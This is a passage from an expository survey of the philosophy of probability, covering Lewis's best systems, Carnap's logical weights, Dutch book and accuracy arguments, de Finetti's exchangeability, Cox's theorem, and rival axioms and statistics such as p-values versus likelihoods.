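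Gillies offers a long-run reading. Suppose one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200, 2% of them defective. The first then makes eight defective frisbees a day and the second makes four. The propensity of 2/3 for a defective frisbee to come from the first machine means that if we pick a frisbee each day and keep only the defective ones, about two-thirds will come from that machine. This is clear and testable, but, as Humphreys points out, it again relies on a reference class. Suárez argues in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* that a variant of the paradox also affects Gillies's theory. On balance, propensities can keep Kolmogorov's calculus if P(I | T) does not have to measure a causal tendency, but anyone who insists that it does needs another calculus.

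### Lewis's best systems

The American philosopher David Lewis wanted chances that apply to single cases without adding tendencies to the world. He started from the idea that the laws of nature are the theorems of the best summary of everything that ever happens. A summary is better if it is simpler and if it is stronger, meaning that it implies more. When Lewis extended this account to chance in 1994, he allowed summaries that include probabilities and added a third virtue, fit. A summary fits better if it gives the actual history a higher probability. Lewis identified chances with the probabilities in the best summary.

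Suppose that in the whole history of the world, a certain kind of coin is tossed 1,000 times and lands heads 503 times. A list of all the results is strong but far from simple. A summary that gives each toss a 0.503 chance of heads makes the actual results only about 2% more probable than a summary that uses 0.5, and 0.5 is simpler, so the best system uses 0.5. A chance of 0.6 would be just as simple, but it would make the actual results about 200 million times less probable than 0.5 does. So the chance can differ slightly from the frequency, and a coin tossed an odd number of times can be fair. If only one atom of a rare kind ever decays, a general law about atoms may still give atoms of that kind a chance of decaying in the next hour.

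Judgements of simplicity depend on language, because we could abbreviate any theory, however complicated, to the single letter T. Lewis replied that we must compare theories in a language whose basic terms stand for natural properties, such as green, rather than artificial mixtures of colours and dates. Empiricists such as Bas van Fraassen doubt that there is a distinction in nature between these kinds of property. There is also no obvious way to weigh simplicity against strength or fit, and if the weighting depends on human psychology, the laws might too. Lewis hoped that the world is such that one system comes out best under any reasonable weighting. Carl Hoefer, by contrast, accepts that the best system is the best for us, and he is willing to include chances for the punctuality of trains.

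In a world with infinitely many independent coin tosses, the actual sequence of results has probability 0 whether the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, so fit as Lewis defined it does not favour either value. Adam Elga suggested that a system fits if the actual history is typical of it, for example by having roughly the right frequencies. A more basic objection, which frequentism also faces, is that the whole history of the world could perhaps be misleading about its chances, just as a coin can land heads nine times out of ten whatever its bias. Lewis's account rules this out by definition, and his critics think he has confused chance with our best evidence about it.

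### The Principal Principle and undermining futures

Lewis also proposed a principle about how chance should guide belief. If C is a reasonable person's credence before she has any evidence, and ch is the chance, then in simplified form

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, someone who learns only that a coin has a 0.5 chance of heads should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. She may ignore the chance if she has better information, for example because she has already seen the coin land. Like Cournot's principle, this is a bridge principle, but it connects chances with what we should believe, including chances that are not close to 0 or 1. Lewis used it to argue that, whatever chances are, they must obey finite additivity. If rational credences are additive and match the known chances, the chances must be additive too.

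The Principal Principle fits badly with Lewis's own account of chance. Suppose that a world's whole history consists of four tosses of a coin and, for simplicity, that the best system sets the chance of heads equal to the overall frequency. The first two tosses gave one head and one tail, and you know that the chance of heads is 1/2. The chance that the last two tosses both land heads is therefore 1/4, and according to the principle this should be your credence too. But if both landed heads, there would be three heads in four tosses, and the chance of heads would be 3/4. Since you know that it is 1/2, you can be certain that this will not happen, which requires a credence of 0 in the same outcome.

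Philosophers call such a sequence an undermining future, because it has a positive chance of happening but would make the chances different if it did. In 1994 Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau proposed a correction. Your credence in an event should match its chance given that the theory of chance you accept is true, rather than its unconditional chance. In the example, the theory implies that exactly two of the four tosses are heads, so the chance of two more heads given the theory is 0, and the contradiction disappears.

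In a large world the correction is tiny. If a million tosses remain and the theory implies that exactly half of them land heads, your credence that the next two both land heads should be 0.24999975 instead of 0.25. But accepting the correction still means giving up the original principle, which Lewis had written in 1980 seemed to capture everything we know about chance.

Propensity theorists do not need it, because if the coin's propensity is 1/2 regardless of how the tosses turn out, two more heads would be only a mild surprise and would not change it. But they have to explain why a tendency that places no strict limits on what happens should determine how confident anyone ought to be. Lewis thought they could not. His own account at least offers a reason, because it treats chances as a summary of the events that a person is trying to predict.

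## Probability as logic and as degree of belief

If probabilities are physical chances, connecting them with what people should believe requires a further principle, such as Lewis's. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) built this connection into the concept of probability by treating a probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion. On his view, the probability of the conclusion given the evidence is the degree of belief in the conclusion that knowing the evidence justifies.

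Keynes held that a claim is probable only relative to some evidence, just as a town is distant only from some other place. When more evidence arrives, the claim has a new probability relative to all the evidence, but its probability relative to the old evidence doesn't change. People have different evidence, so the probabilities that matter to them differ. But what a given body of evidence supports does not depend on anyone's opinion. Keynes argued that when we say Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we don't just mean that we feel inclined to agree with Darwin.

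Keynes thought that nobody could define this relation in simpler terms and that it does not always have a numerical value. In his view, mathematicians had often used the word "probability" only for the cases that suit algebra, so their calculus covers only part of the subject.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, discussed the book with Keynes as an undergraduate and criticised it in a 1922 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. Ramsey (1922) doubted that "my carpet is blue" has any probability given only that "Napoleon was a great general". In a 1926 essay he wrote that he did not perceive the relations Keynes described. He suspected that others did not either, because they agree so little about which relation holds between two given propositions.

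In *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes observes that this argument is psychological and that hardly anyone now defends a view like Keynes's. The argument is not conclusive, since some people cannot see that a valid proof is valid. But people can settle a dispute about a proof by checking it line by line, and Keynes had no comparable procedure for probabilities, though Carnap tried to supply one.

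### Carnap's weights

Carnap's method starts with a simple formal language, such as one with names for two emeralds, a and b, and a single property, green. The most detailed descriptions this language allows, which Carnap called state descriptions, are that both emeralds are green, that only a is, that only b is, and that neither is. He grouped those that differ only in which emerald is which, and called each group a structure description. This language has three structure descriptions, in which two, one or none of the emeralds are green.

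We give each state description a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. We can give every state description the same weight, or we can divide the total equally among the structures and then divide each structure's share among its state descriptions.

| State description | Structure | Equal weight on structures | Equal weight on state descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b are green | two green | 1/3 | 1/4 |
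| only a is green | one green | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| only b is green | one green | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| neither is green | none green | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The probability of a statement is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. With equal weight on structures, the probability that b is green is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. If we then find that a is green, only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability that b is green rises to

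(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

If all state descriptions have equal weight, the probability that the second emerald is green, given that the first is green, is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4), or 1/2, the same as before the first was observed. In a larger language of the same kind, observing a thousand green emeralds would not change the probability for the next one either, because under these weights the colour of each emerald is independent of the others, like a separate toss of a fair coin.

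Carnap chose the first weighting, arguing that only differences in quality should count, not differences in labels. This gives more weight to uniform worlds, so evidence of uniformity affects what we should expect. If the first N emeralds are all green, the next is green with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2), which Laplace had already proposed as his "rule of succession".

Both weightings satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, and so do infinitely many others that allow learning from experience. Carnap could say in favour of his own only that it was simple and natural. By 1963 he had replaced it with a whole family of rules. Suppose that every individual belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that s_j of the first s individuals belong to kind j. The probability that the next one does too is then

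(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

where λ is a positive number that sets how slowly we learn. If six of the first ten balls from a bag are red and there are three possible colours, the probability that the next is red is 7/13, or about 0.54, for λ = 3. It is 0.4 for λ = 30. As λ gets smaller it approaches the observed share of 0.6, and as λ gets larger it approaches 1/3. Nothing in logic determines λ, which is awkward for a theory of logical probability.

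Carnap's approach had more trouble with laws of nature. Under his original weights, if we have seen 99 emeralds and all were green, the next one has a probability of 100/101 of being green. But if there are 999 emeralds in all, the probability that every one is green is only 1/10. In an infinite universe it is 0, however many green emeralds we have seen. It is also 0 for every λ in the later family.

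The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a problem that affects any rule of this kind. In 1955 he introduced the word "grue". In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue, that we examine emerald a today and find it green, and that nobody will examine emerald b before 2100. Then a is also grue. In a language with the word "green", Carnap's method gives a probability of 2/3 that b is green. In a language with "grue" instead, it gives a probability of 2/3 that b is grue, which means that b is blue.

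One obvious objection is that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse combination, would need to mention a date to define "green". No sensible person would predict a blue emerald, but the form of the sentences doesn't explain why. Lewis's natural properties, which he needed for his best systems, would exclude "grue", but appealing to them adds a claim about the world to the logic.

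The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos also pointed out that scientists change their vocabulary as they learn more, and that on Carnap's account this changes how strongly the old evidence supports a theory. Some philosophers, such as Patrick Maher, still defend Carnap's programme. Others, such as Timothy Williamson, keep objective probabilities but give up the formula. Williamson assumes that hypotheses have an intrinsic plausibility before any investigation, that this plausibility obeys the axioms, and that we need no procedure for measuring it. This avoids the problem of choosing a language, but Ramsey's complaint about Keynes applies equally to Williamson.

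### Betting prices

Ramsey instead treated probability as a person's degree of confidence. Logic can require your degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, but it cannot determine how strongly you should believe that it will rain tomorrow. De Finetti independently reached a similar view and defined a person's probabilities by the bets she finds fair. Suppose a ticket pays €1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Your credence in A is 0.4 if 40 cents is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

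Now suppose your credences are 0.4 in A and 0.5 in not-A. A bettor buys a ticket on each from you, for 40 cents and 50 cents. Exactly one ticket will pay, so you receive 90 cents and pay out €1, which gives the bettor a sure profit of 10 cents. If your credences added up to more than 1, he would sell you both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book.

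The multiplication rule follows in a similar way. Suppose a ticket on B pays €1 if A and B are both true, but refunds your money if A is false. If your price for it is 40 cents, your credence in B given A is 0.4. You could get the same payments from an ordinary ticket on "A and B" together with a ticket that pays 40 cents if A is false. If your credence in A is 0.5, the second ticket is worth 20 cents to you. Your price for the ticket on "A and B" must therefore be the remaining 20 cents, which is 0.5 × 0.4 euros. At any other price, a bettor could buy either the conditional ticket or the pair from you, whichever was cheaper, and sell you the other.

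If your credences obey the calculus, nobody can make a Dutch book against you from a finite number of bets. By your own credences, each bet at your fair price has an average gain of zero, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain. The Dutch book argument needs this converse, as Hájek has stressed, because without it everyone might be open to a Dutch book, whatever their credences.

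The argument assumes that you have exactly one fair price for each ticket. Many people would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket on an unfamiliar horse and would sell one for no less than 20, which does not seem irrational. It also assumes that a bet is worth as much to you alongside other bets as it is alone, and that money is equally valuable to you whatever happens. During a solar eclipse in August 1999, for example, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds. The price he was willing to pay is a poor guide to his credence, since he could not have spent the winnings. A bet can also change the event it concerns, because somebody who stakes a fortune on sleeping well may lie awake. Some of these difficulties disappear if we measure the prizes by how much a person values them and ask only which price she thinks fair.

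She could avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, but Ramsey saw the loss as a symptom of a worse problem, that she values the same options differently depending on how they are offered. One ticket on A and another on not-A are together worth exactly €1, but with credences of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in not-A, she values them at a total of 90 cents when they are offered separately. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on the form in which the options come, and he was surely right about this example. But in general his diagnosis requires a package to be worth the sum of its parts, which a critic of the argument may reject.

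Ramsey also changed his mind about what the theory describes. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize the probability-weighted average value of the outcome, and no longer as part of a psychology of belief. He had already shown how to derive credences and values together from a person's preferences. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) derives probabilities without relying on this theory of action. Its axioms concern a person's judgements about which of two claims is more probable, and if she obeys them, exactly one probability function represents these judgements. She can still make other mistakes in her decisions.

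### Accuracy instead of money

In 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce proposed an argument that does not involve bets or preferences. He judged credences by how far they are from the truth. One common measure of this distance is the Brier score, which meteorologists use for forecasts. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences, so a lower score is better.

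For credences of 0.4 in A and 0.5 in not-A, the score is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if A is true, and 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it is false. Credences of 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, score 0.605 if A is true and 0.405 if it is false. The second pair has the lower score and is therefore more accurate in either case, and you can work this out without knowing anything about A. De Finetti had proved for the Brier score that whenever credences violate the calculus, others that obey it are more accurate in every possible case, and that credences that obey the calculus are never beaten in this way by ones that violate it. Joyce extended the result to a wider class of measures.

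Not every measure gives this result. If we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, both pairs score 1.1 if A is true and 0.9 if it is false, and no other pair does better in both cases. Defenders of the argument object that plain differences reward exaggeration. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 would expect a difference of 0.48 from the truth if she kept it, but only 0.4 if she raised it to 1. This is a good reason to reject plain differences for a person who already thinks that 0.6 can be a reasonable credence and who calculates her expectations with probabilities. A critic can say that the objection therefore relies on part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

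### Learning a frequency without believing in chances

Neither argument determines which credences you should have. You can be coherent and still be 0.999 confident of something absurd. Ramsey wanted more than coherence. He thought that if someone habitually infers from a toadstool's yellow colour that it is unwholesome, the best credence for her to have in that conclusion is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

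De Finetti did not add a requirement of this kind, but he still had to explain how people learn from data. Part of the answer is conditioning, the rule that when you become certain of some evidence, your new credence in a claim should equal your old credence in it given that evidence. People who accept both this rule and the calculus are called Bayesians. But statisticians typically write as if a coin had an unknown chance of heads, which they estimate by tossing it, and de Finetti denied that such chances exist.

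He solved the problem with a theorem about exchangeable sequences. For you, a sequence of tosses is exchangeable if your credence in any particular series of results depends only on how many heads it contains, and not on their order. You must, for example, give HHT, HTH and THH the same credence. De Finetti proved that if an endless sequence is exchangeable for you, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that your credence in any particular series with k heads and n − k tails is

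∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

The formula averages over the values of p, with weights given by μ. For each p, it takes the probability the series would have if the tosses were independent and each had a chance p of heads. If μ puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8, your credence in heads on the first two tosses is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Your credence in heads on the first toss is 0.5, so after one head your credence in another is 0.34/0.5, or 0.68.

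Someone who believes in chances would say that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 and that she does not know which. For de Finetti, p is the frequency of heads in a very long series, and μ represents your credences about that frequency. Conditioning on more tosses moves the weight of μ towards values near the observed frequency. You therefore behave exactly like a statistician estimating an unknown chance, although you assumed only that order does not matter. Two people with different distributions will come to agree if neither rules out the true frequency in advance. If heads come up in 70 of 100 tosses, someone who spread μ evenly over all values has a credence of 71/102 in another head, or about 0.70. Someone who allowed only 0.2 and 0.8 has a credence of almost exactly 0.8, and it will stay there even if heads keep coming up in about 70% of tosses.

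Carnap's weights are a special case. If μ is spread evenly over the values of p, the credence in two heads is the average of p², which is 1/3, and the credence in a head followed by a tail is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. Carnap got the same weights by giving structures equal weight. Giving state descriptions equal weight corresponds to putting all of μ on p = 1/2, which is why it does not allow learning.

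The theorem requires an infinite sequence, or one that could continue indefinitely. If we draw both balls from an urn with one red and one black, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no average of independent draws makes two reds impossible while leaving one red possible.

A more serious limit is that exchangeable credences ignore patterns. After 50 repetitions of HT, most of us would expect a head, but a person who still regards the sequence as exchangeable has the same credence in a head as if the results had come in any other order. To expect a head because of the pattern, she would need to have given some credence to such patterns at the start, so her credences would not have been exchangeable. Believers in physical chance think they can explain when it is appropriate to regard tosses as exchangeable, namely when the coin has the same chance of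 heads on every toss and the tosses are independent. De Finetti thought this explained nothing, because any evidence for a constant chance is evidence about the results themselves.

### Cox's theorem and twelve points

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the calculus without using frequencies or bets. He represented the degree of belief in one claim given another as a number, and made two main assumptions about these numbers. The first is that your degree of belief in not-V, given some information, depends only on your degree of belief in V given the same information. The second is that your degree of belief in "V and W" depends only on your degree of belief in V and your degree of belief in W given V. For example, how confident you are that tomorrow will be wet and windy depends only on how confident you are that it will be wet and how confident you are that it will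 be windy if it is wet.

Let F be the function that combines two degrees of belief in the second assumption. There are two ways to apply it to three claims, because we can begin by combining the first two or the last two. If both ways must give the same answer, then

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Mathematicians call such a function associative. Cox showed that if F is also smooth enough, it must be multiplication, apart from a change of scale. With a similar argument about negation, he concluded that degrees of belief must be probabilities, again apart from a change of scale.

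That qualification separates Cox's result from the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone reports the square of each probability, so that heads and tails on a fair coin both get 1/4. Her numbers don't add up to 1, and she would lose money if she used them as betting prices. Cox's result still allows them, because taking square roots turns them into ordinary probabilities.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents the theorem as a proof that, under certain natural assumptions, probability is the only consistent extension of logic to partial truths. But the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had shown in the 1990s that the theorem needs stronger assumptions than it appears to. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (2011) constructed degrees of belief about only twelve weighted possibilities, divided into four groups of three. In the table, the first step is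 the degree of belief in a group's first member, given that one of its first two is true. The second step is the degree of belief that one of the first two is true, given that one of the three is.

| Relative weights | First step | Second step | First member, given the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
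| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | slightly less than 3/19 |

The last column shows what F gives for the two steps. F is ordinary multiplication in the first three rows, and in the last row its value is slightly less than the product. We can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. If we start with the first two, the first row gives 3/11, and the third row then gives 3/19. If we start with the last two, the second row gives 5/19, and the fourth row then gives slightly less than 3/19. F is therefore not associative, so no change of scale can turn these degrees of belief into probabilities.

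Cox's argument does not rule this out. The three fractions never occur together in one chain of claims about the twelve possibilities, so nobody with these beliefs ever has to combine all three. The beliefs are still all very close to ordinary probabilities, they obey the addition rule, and F can be as smooth as required.

Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all numbers, as Paul Snow had pointed out. He thought this helped little, because assuming that a smooth function is associative already amounts to assuming multiplication, whatever the function has to do with belief. The alternative is to assume that there are enough claims for every combination of degrees of belief to occur, at least approximately. This requires either an infinite domain or applying the same rules to many finite domains at once. For example, one can add an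 endless series of coin tosses to any problem. All these versions exclude a person whose beliefs have only finitely many degrees, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that most of the correct proofs do not cover the throw of two dice. Their version replaces the infinite domain with the requirement that the rules still work if we consider the same events happening twice. They also assume that degrees of belief change continuously along a growing sequence of events, which gives countable additivity.

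### Jaynes's robot

Jaynes based a theory of inference on Cox's theorem. He imagined a robot that reasons about true or false propositions. It represents uncertainty by real numbers, agrees with common sense, uses all its information and gets the same result whatever order the information comes in. It must also assign the same probabilities in two problems if it has the same information in both. Terenin and Draper note that Jaynes insisted on starting from finite sets, although his proof used a lemma that Halpern had shown to require an infinite set.

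The requirement of equal probabilities for equal information makes Jaynes an objective Bayesian. For a subjective Bayesian such as de Finetti, two reasonable people with the same evidence can have different credences. Jaynes thought that at most one of them could be right, so he needed a rule for choosing the initial probabilities. His rule was to maximise the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

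H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If the robot knows only that a die has six faces, it assigns each face a probability of 1/6. If it also knows that the average throw is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, it assigns the faces from one to six probabilities of about 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. This is the flattest distribution with an average of 4.5, so it adds as little as possible to what the robot knows.

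*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) treats both Bayes's theorem and the maximum entropy rule as logical constraints on inference. This is plausible for Bayes's theorem, which follows from the multiplication rule and the fact that "A and B" means the same as "B and A". (The theorem relates credences at a single time, so it does not by itself show that people should change their credences by conditioning.) It is more doubtful for the entropy rule, whose results depend on how we divide up the cases, as do those of the principle of indifference. If we apply the rule to the four state descriptions of two emeralds, each gets 1/4, and the robot learns nothing about b from seeing a. If we apply it to the three structures instead, we get Carnap's weights, and the robot does learn. With infinitely many cases there may be no flattest distribution, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no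 general theory determines which extra constraint to add.

### Different premises, similar rules

As Terenin and Draper observe, all of Kolmogorov's axioms except countable additivity are theorems in both de Finetti's system and Jaynes's, so one can prove a result in either and use it in the other. Countable additivity requires an additional assumption in both systems, such as infinitely many bets for de Finetti or continuity for Jaynes. The accuracy argument leads to the same finite rules. Agreement among the three arguments can seem to show that the rules must be right.

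The arguments for the probability calculus are not fully independent. Carnap did not derive the calculus, since he began with weights that add up to 1. The arguments from bets and accuracy and Cox's theorem all assume that a person's belief in each claim has exactly one number. Keynes denied this, and it fails for a person whose buying and selling prices for a bet differ. The people who made these arguments also knew which rules they hoped to reach. When a measure of accuracy or a function F did not lead to those rules, they had a reason to look for an assumption that excluded it. But because several arguments reach the same rules, the calculus does not depend on any single one. A person who sees nothing wrong with a sure loss may still care about accuracy. Halpern himself did not suggest abandoning probability, which he thought had many other justifications.

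The convergence gives much less support to any particular account of what probability is. If two accounts imply the same theorems, the success of the theorems cannot favour either account. Cox's axioms also leave the values of the probabilities open, just as Kolmogorov's do for a loaded die. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) treats probability as a measure of evidence and proposes axioms that would fix these values, but the calculus alone does not require anyone to accept them. After one emerald is observed to be green, Carnap's original theory gives a probability of 2/3 that the next is green. An objective Bayesian who maximised entropy over the state descriptions would give 1/2, and de Finetti would allow either answer. All three accept the same finite rules, but they disagree about whether a person who answers 1/2 has made a mistake.

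## Where agreement on the calculus stops: rival axioms and rival statistics

Kolmogorov's full system goes beyond the finite rules that de Finetti, Carnap and Jaynes shared. Some mathematicians, philosophers and physicists would change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists systems where the set of all possible outcomes need not have probability 1, where the probabilities of mutually exclusive events need not add up, and where probabilities can be infinitesimal (positive, but smaller than every positive real number). The best-known proposals make smaller changes than these.

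### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti rejected countable additivity because it limits what a person may believe. In a lottery over the whole numbers, it rules out giving every ticket the same probability, because that probability would have to be 0 and the probabilities of the tickets must add up to 1. Some finite group of tickets, perhaps the first thousand or the first billion, must therefore have at least 99% of the total probability, although infinitely many tickets remain. De Finetti thought the axioms should exclude only incoherent opinions, and a person who treats all the tickets alike is not incoherent, since no finite set of bets on the draw can guarantee her a loss.

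But new information can lead her into a sure loss. Suppose there are two such lotteries with winning numbers X and Y. She treats them alike, so if we ignore ties, her credence that Y is larger is 1/2. If she then learns that X is five million, she becomes certain that Y is larger, because only finitely many numbers are that small. Any other value of X would have the same effect. A bettor can therefore pay her 50 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if Y is larger, show her X, and sell the ticket back to her for €1. She loses 50 cents whatever the numbers are. Countable additivity prevents this, because her present credence must then be an average of the credences she might have after seeing X.

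A defender can say that nobody could run such a lottery, but this reply also weakens the lottery argument against countable additivity. A better reply is that someone who foresees the trick can refuse to sell the first ticket at that price.

The American statistician Leonard Savage followed de Finetti in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but nearly all research in probability assumes countable additivity, because the axiom lets mathematicians use measure theory. Bayesian statisticians still use something like the lottery, called an improper prior. A prior is a distribution of credences before the data arrive, and an improper one might give equal weight to every possible size of a drug's effect, so that the total weight is infinite. Kolmogorov's axioms do not allow this, but the credences after the data arrive often satisfy them. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the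 Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists the choice between proper and improper priors among the topics for future guidance on drug trials.

### Conditional probability first

Kolmogorov defined the probability of A given B as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Hájek argued in a 2003 paper that conditional probability cannot be this ratio. If we choose a point on the globe at random and learn that it is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, but the equator has probability 0, so the ratio is 0/0. Kolmogorov's general definition covers this case once we specify a partition, but it does not cover conditions that have no probability at all. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that you toss it, is 1/2, even if your decision to toss it has no probability. Kolmogorov thought that some uncertain events have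 no probability, so he could not easily dismiss this example.

Popper and Rényi therefore started from P(A | B). In Rényi's system, each permitted condition C has its own countably additive probability function, with P(C | C) = 1, and the functions for different conditions fit together by a multiplication rule:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

The full set of outcomes need not be a permitted condition, so we can treat all whole numbers equally without de Finetti's lottery. We can permit only finite, non-empty sets as conditions and let P(A | C) be the share of C's members that belong to A. Given that a number is from 1 to 10, it is even with probability 1/2 and is 7 with probability 1/10. The numbers have no unconditional probabilities that would have to add up to 1. Popper went further and permitted every condition, including contradictory ones.

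If the probability given an event of probability 0 has to be the same whatever the partition, we must choose between the two answers for the great circle. Suppose a point on any meridian is within 30 degrees of the equator with probability 1/3. The probability for the whole globe is 1/2, so it is no longer an average of the conditional probabilities. An answer of 1/2 restores the average but makes some parts of the circle more likely than others of the same length, although the circle looks the same all the way round.

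Textbooks still define conditional probability as a ratio. Primitive conditional probabilities are common mainly in philosophy, but game theorists also use them to describe what a player believes after a move she had given probability 0.

### Sets of probabilities

Other critics object to the assumption that one function P can describe a person's uncertainty. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single P makes the preferred bet more probable in both cases. If red is more probable than black, adding the probability of yellow to both makes "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow".

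We can instead represent the person's uncertainty by the set of all probability functions that fit what she knows. Red has probability 1/3 in all of them, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. If she judges each bet by its lowest probability, she compares 1/3 with 0 for the first pair and 2/3 with 1/3 for the second, and she makes both popular choices. These lowest probabilities are not additive, since they are 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow". But every function in the set obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, so the proposal keeps the calculus and drops only the assumption that a person has exactly one probability function.

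Learning something new can make such a person's credences less precise. Suppose you toss a fair coin without looking, and you know nothing about some claim, so your credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both answers tells you that they match, so either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Heads is now exactly as probable as the claim, so your credence in heads also ranges from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if she had told you that they do not match. Critics find it absurd that you should lose a precise credence of 1/2 whichever answer she gives. Defenders reply that she has linked the coin to a claim you know nothing about.

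Practitioners make modest use of sets and intervals of probability, for example in engineering risk analysis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities from 66% to 100%. Statisticians come close to using a set when they repeat a Bayesian analysis with several priors, and the European Medicines Agency wants to settle which of these repeated analyses it should require.

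### Games and quantum measurements

In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, Shafer and Vovk proposed a foundation that begins with a three-player game instead of a probability function. Each day Forecaster announces a price for a ticket that pays €1 if, say, it rains. Skeptic buys or sells as many tickets as he likes, as long as he cannot go bankrupt. Reality then decides whether it rains. The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital that guarantees Skeptic at least €1 if the event happens. In the example for Ville's theorem, the gambler turned €3 into €8 whenever heads did not fall behind in three tosses, so he would have needed 3/8 of a euro to end with €1, which matches the event's ordinary probability of 3/8.

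Kolmogorov's system requires a probability for every set of possible weather histories that counts as an event, but Forecaster has to price only tomorrow's rain, by any method she likes. A law of large numbers still holds, without the assumption that rain has a true probability. Skeptic has a strategy that makes him infinitely rich unless the average difference between the outcomes and the forecasts approaches 0. Cournot's principle becomes the prediction that Skeptic will not multiply his capital by a large factor. When Forecaster's prices are too few to determine an event's price, the event's upper and lower probabilities differ, as they do for Ellsberg's urn. If her prices come from an ordinary probability function, the game leads to the standard theorems. Few mathematicians have adopted the game as a foundation, but statisticians increasingly use its methods to test hypotheses by betting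 against them.

Quantum physics depends on a probability calculus that differs from Kolmogorov's. Suppose physicists can measure either A or A′ on one particle and either B or B′ on a distant one, and each result is +1 or −1. If all four quantities had values in one probability space, and the choice of measurement on one side made no difference on the other, then A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) would always be 2 or −2, because one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so its average could not exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have found averages above 2. Each pair of quantities that physicists can measure together fits an ordinary probability space, but no single space fits all the pairs. In the quantum calculus, "A is +1 and A′ is +1" need not be an event, so the events do not form a field as Axiom I requires. Physicists can keep Kolmogorov's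 axioms by using a separate space for each choice of measurements, which is enough to analyse the results of any one experiment.

### Nine heads and three tails

None of these departures matters for twelve tosses of a coin, but statisticians who accept all of Kolmogorov's axioms can still disagree about what the tosses show. Suppose a coin has landed heads nine times and tails three times, and we want to know whether it favours heads. Frequentists often calculate a p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to heads as this one.

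If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, such results have 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads, and the p-value is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073

If the plan was instead to stop at the third tail, such results need at least 12 tosses. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, so the p-value is

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same sequence of coin tosses counts as evidence of bias under one plan but not the other.

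A Bayesian uses the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for each possible chance p of heads. It is 220p⁹(1 − p)³ if the plan was to toss 12 times. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it is 55p⁹(1 − p)³, because the last toss must be a tail and the other two tails can be anywhere among the first 11. The two functions differ only in the constants 220 and 55, which cancel in Bayes's theorem. If the Bayesian's prior was spread evenly over all values of p, her credence that the coin favours tails is now 378/8192, or about 0.046, under either plan. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a general account of Bayesian statistics, adds the condition that the stopping rule must not itself depend on the unknown chance. If the person tossing already knew the bias and stopped because of it, the moment of stopping would be evidence about the bias.

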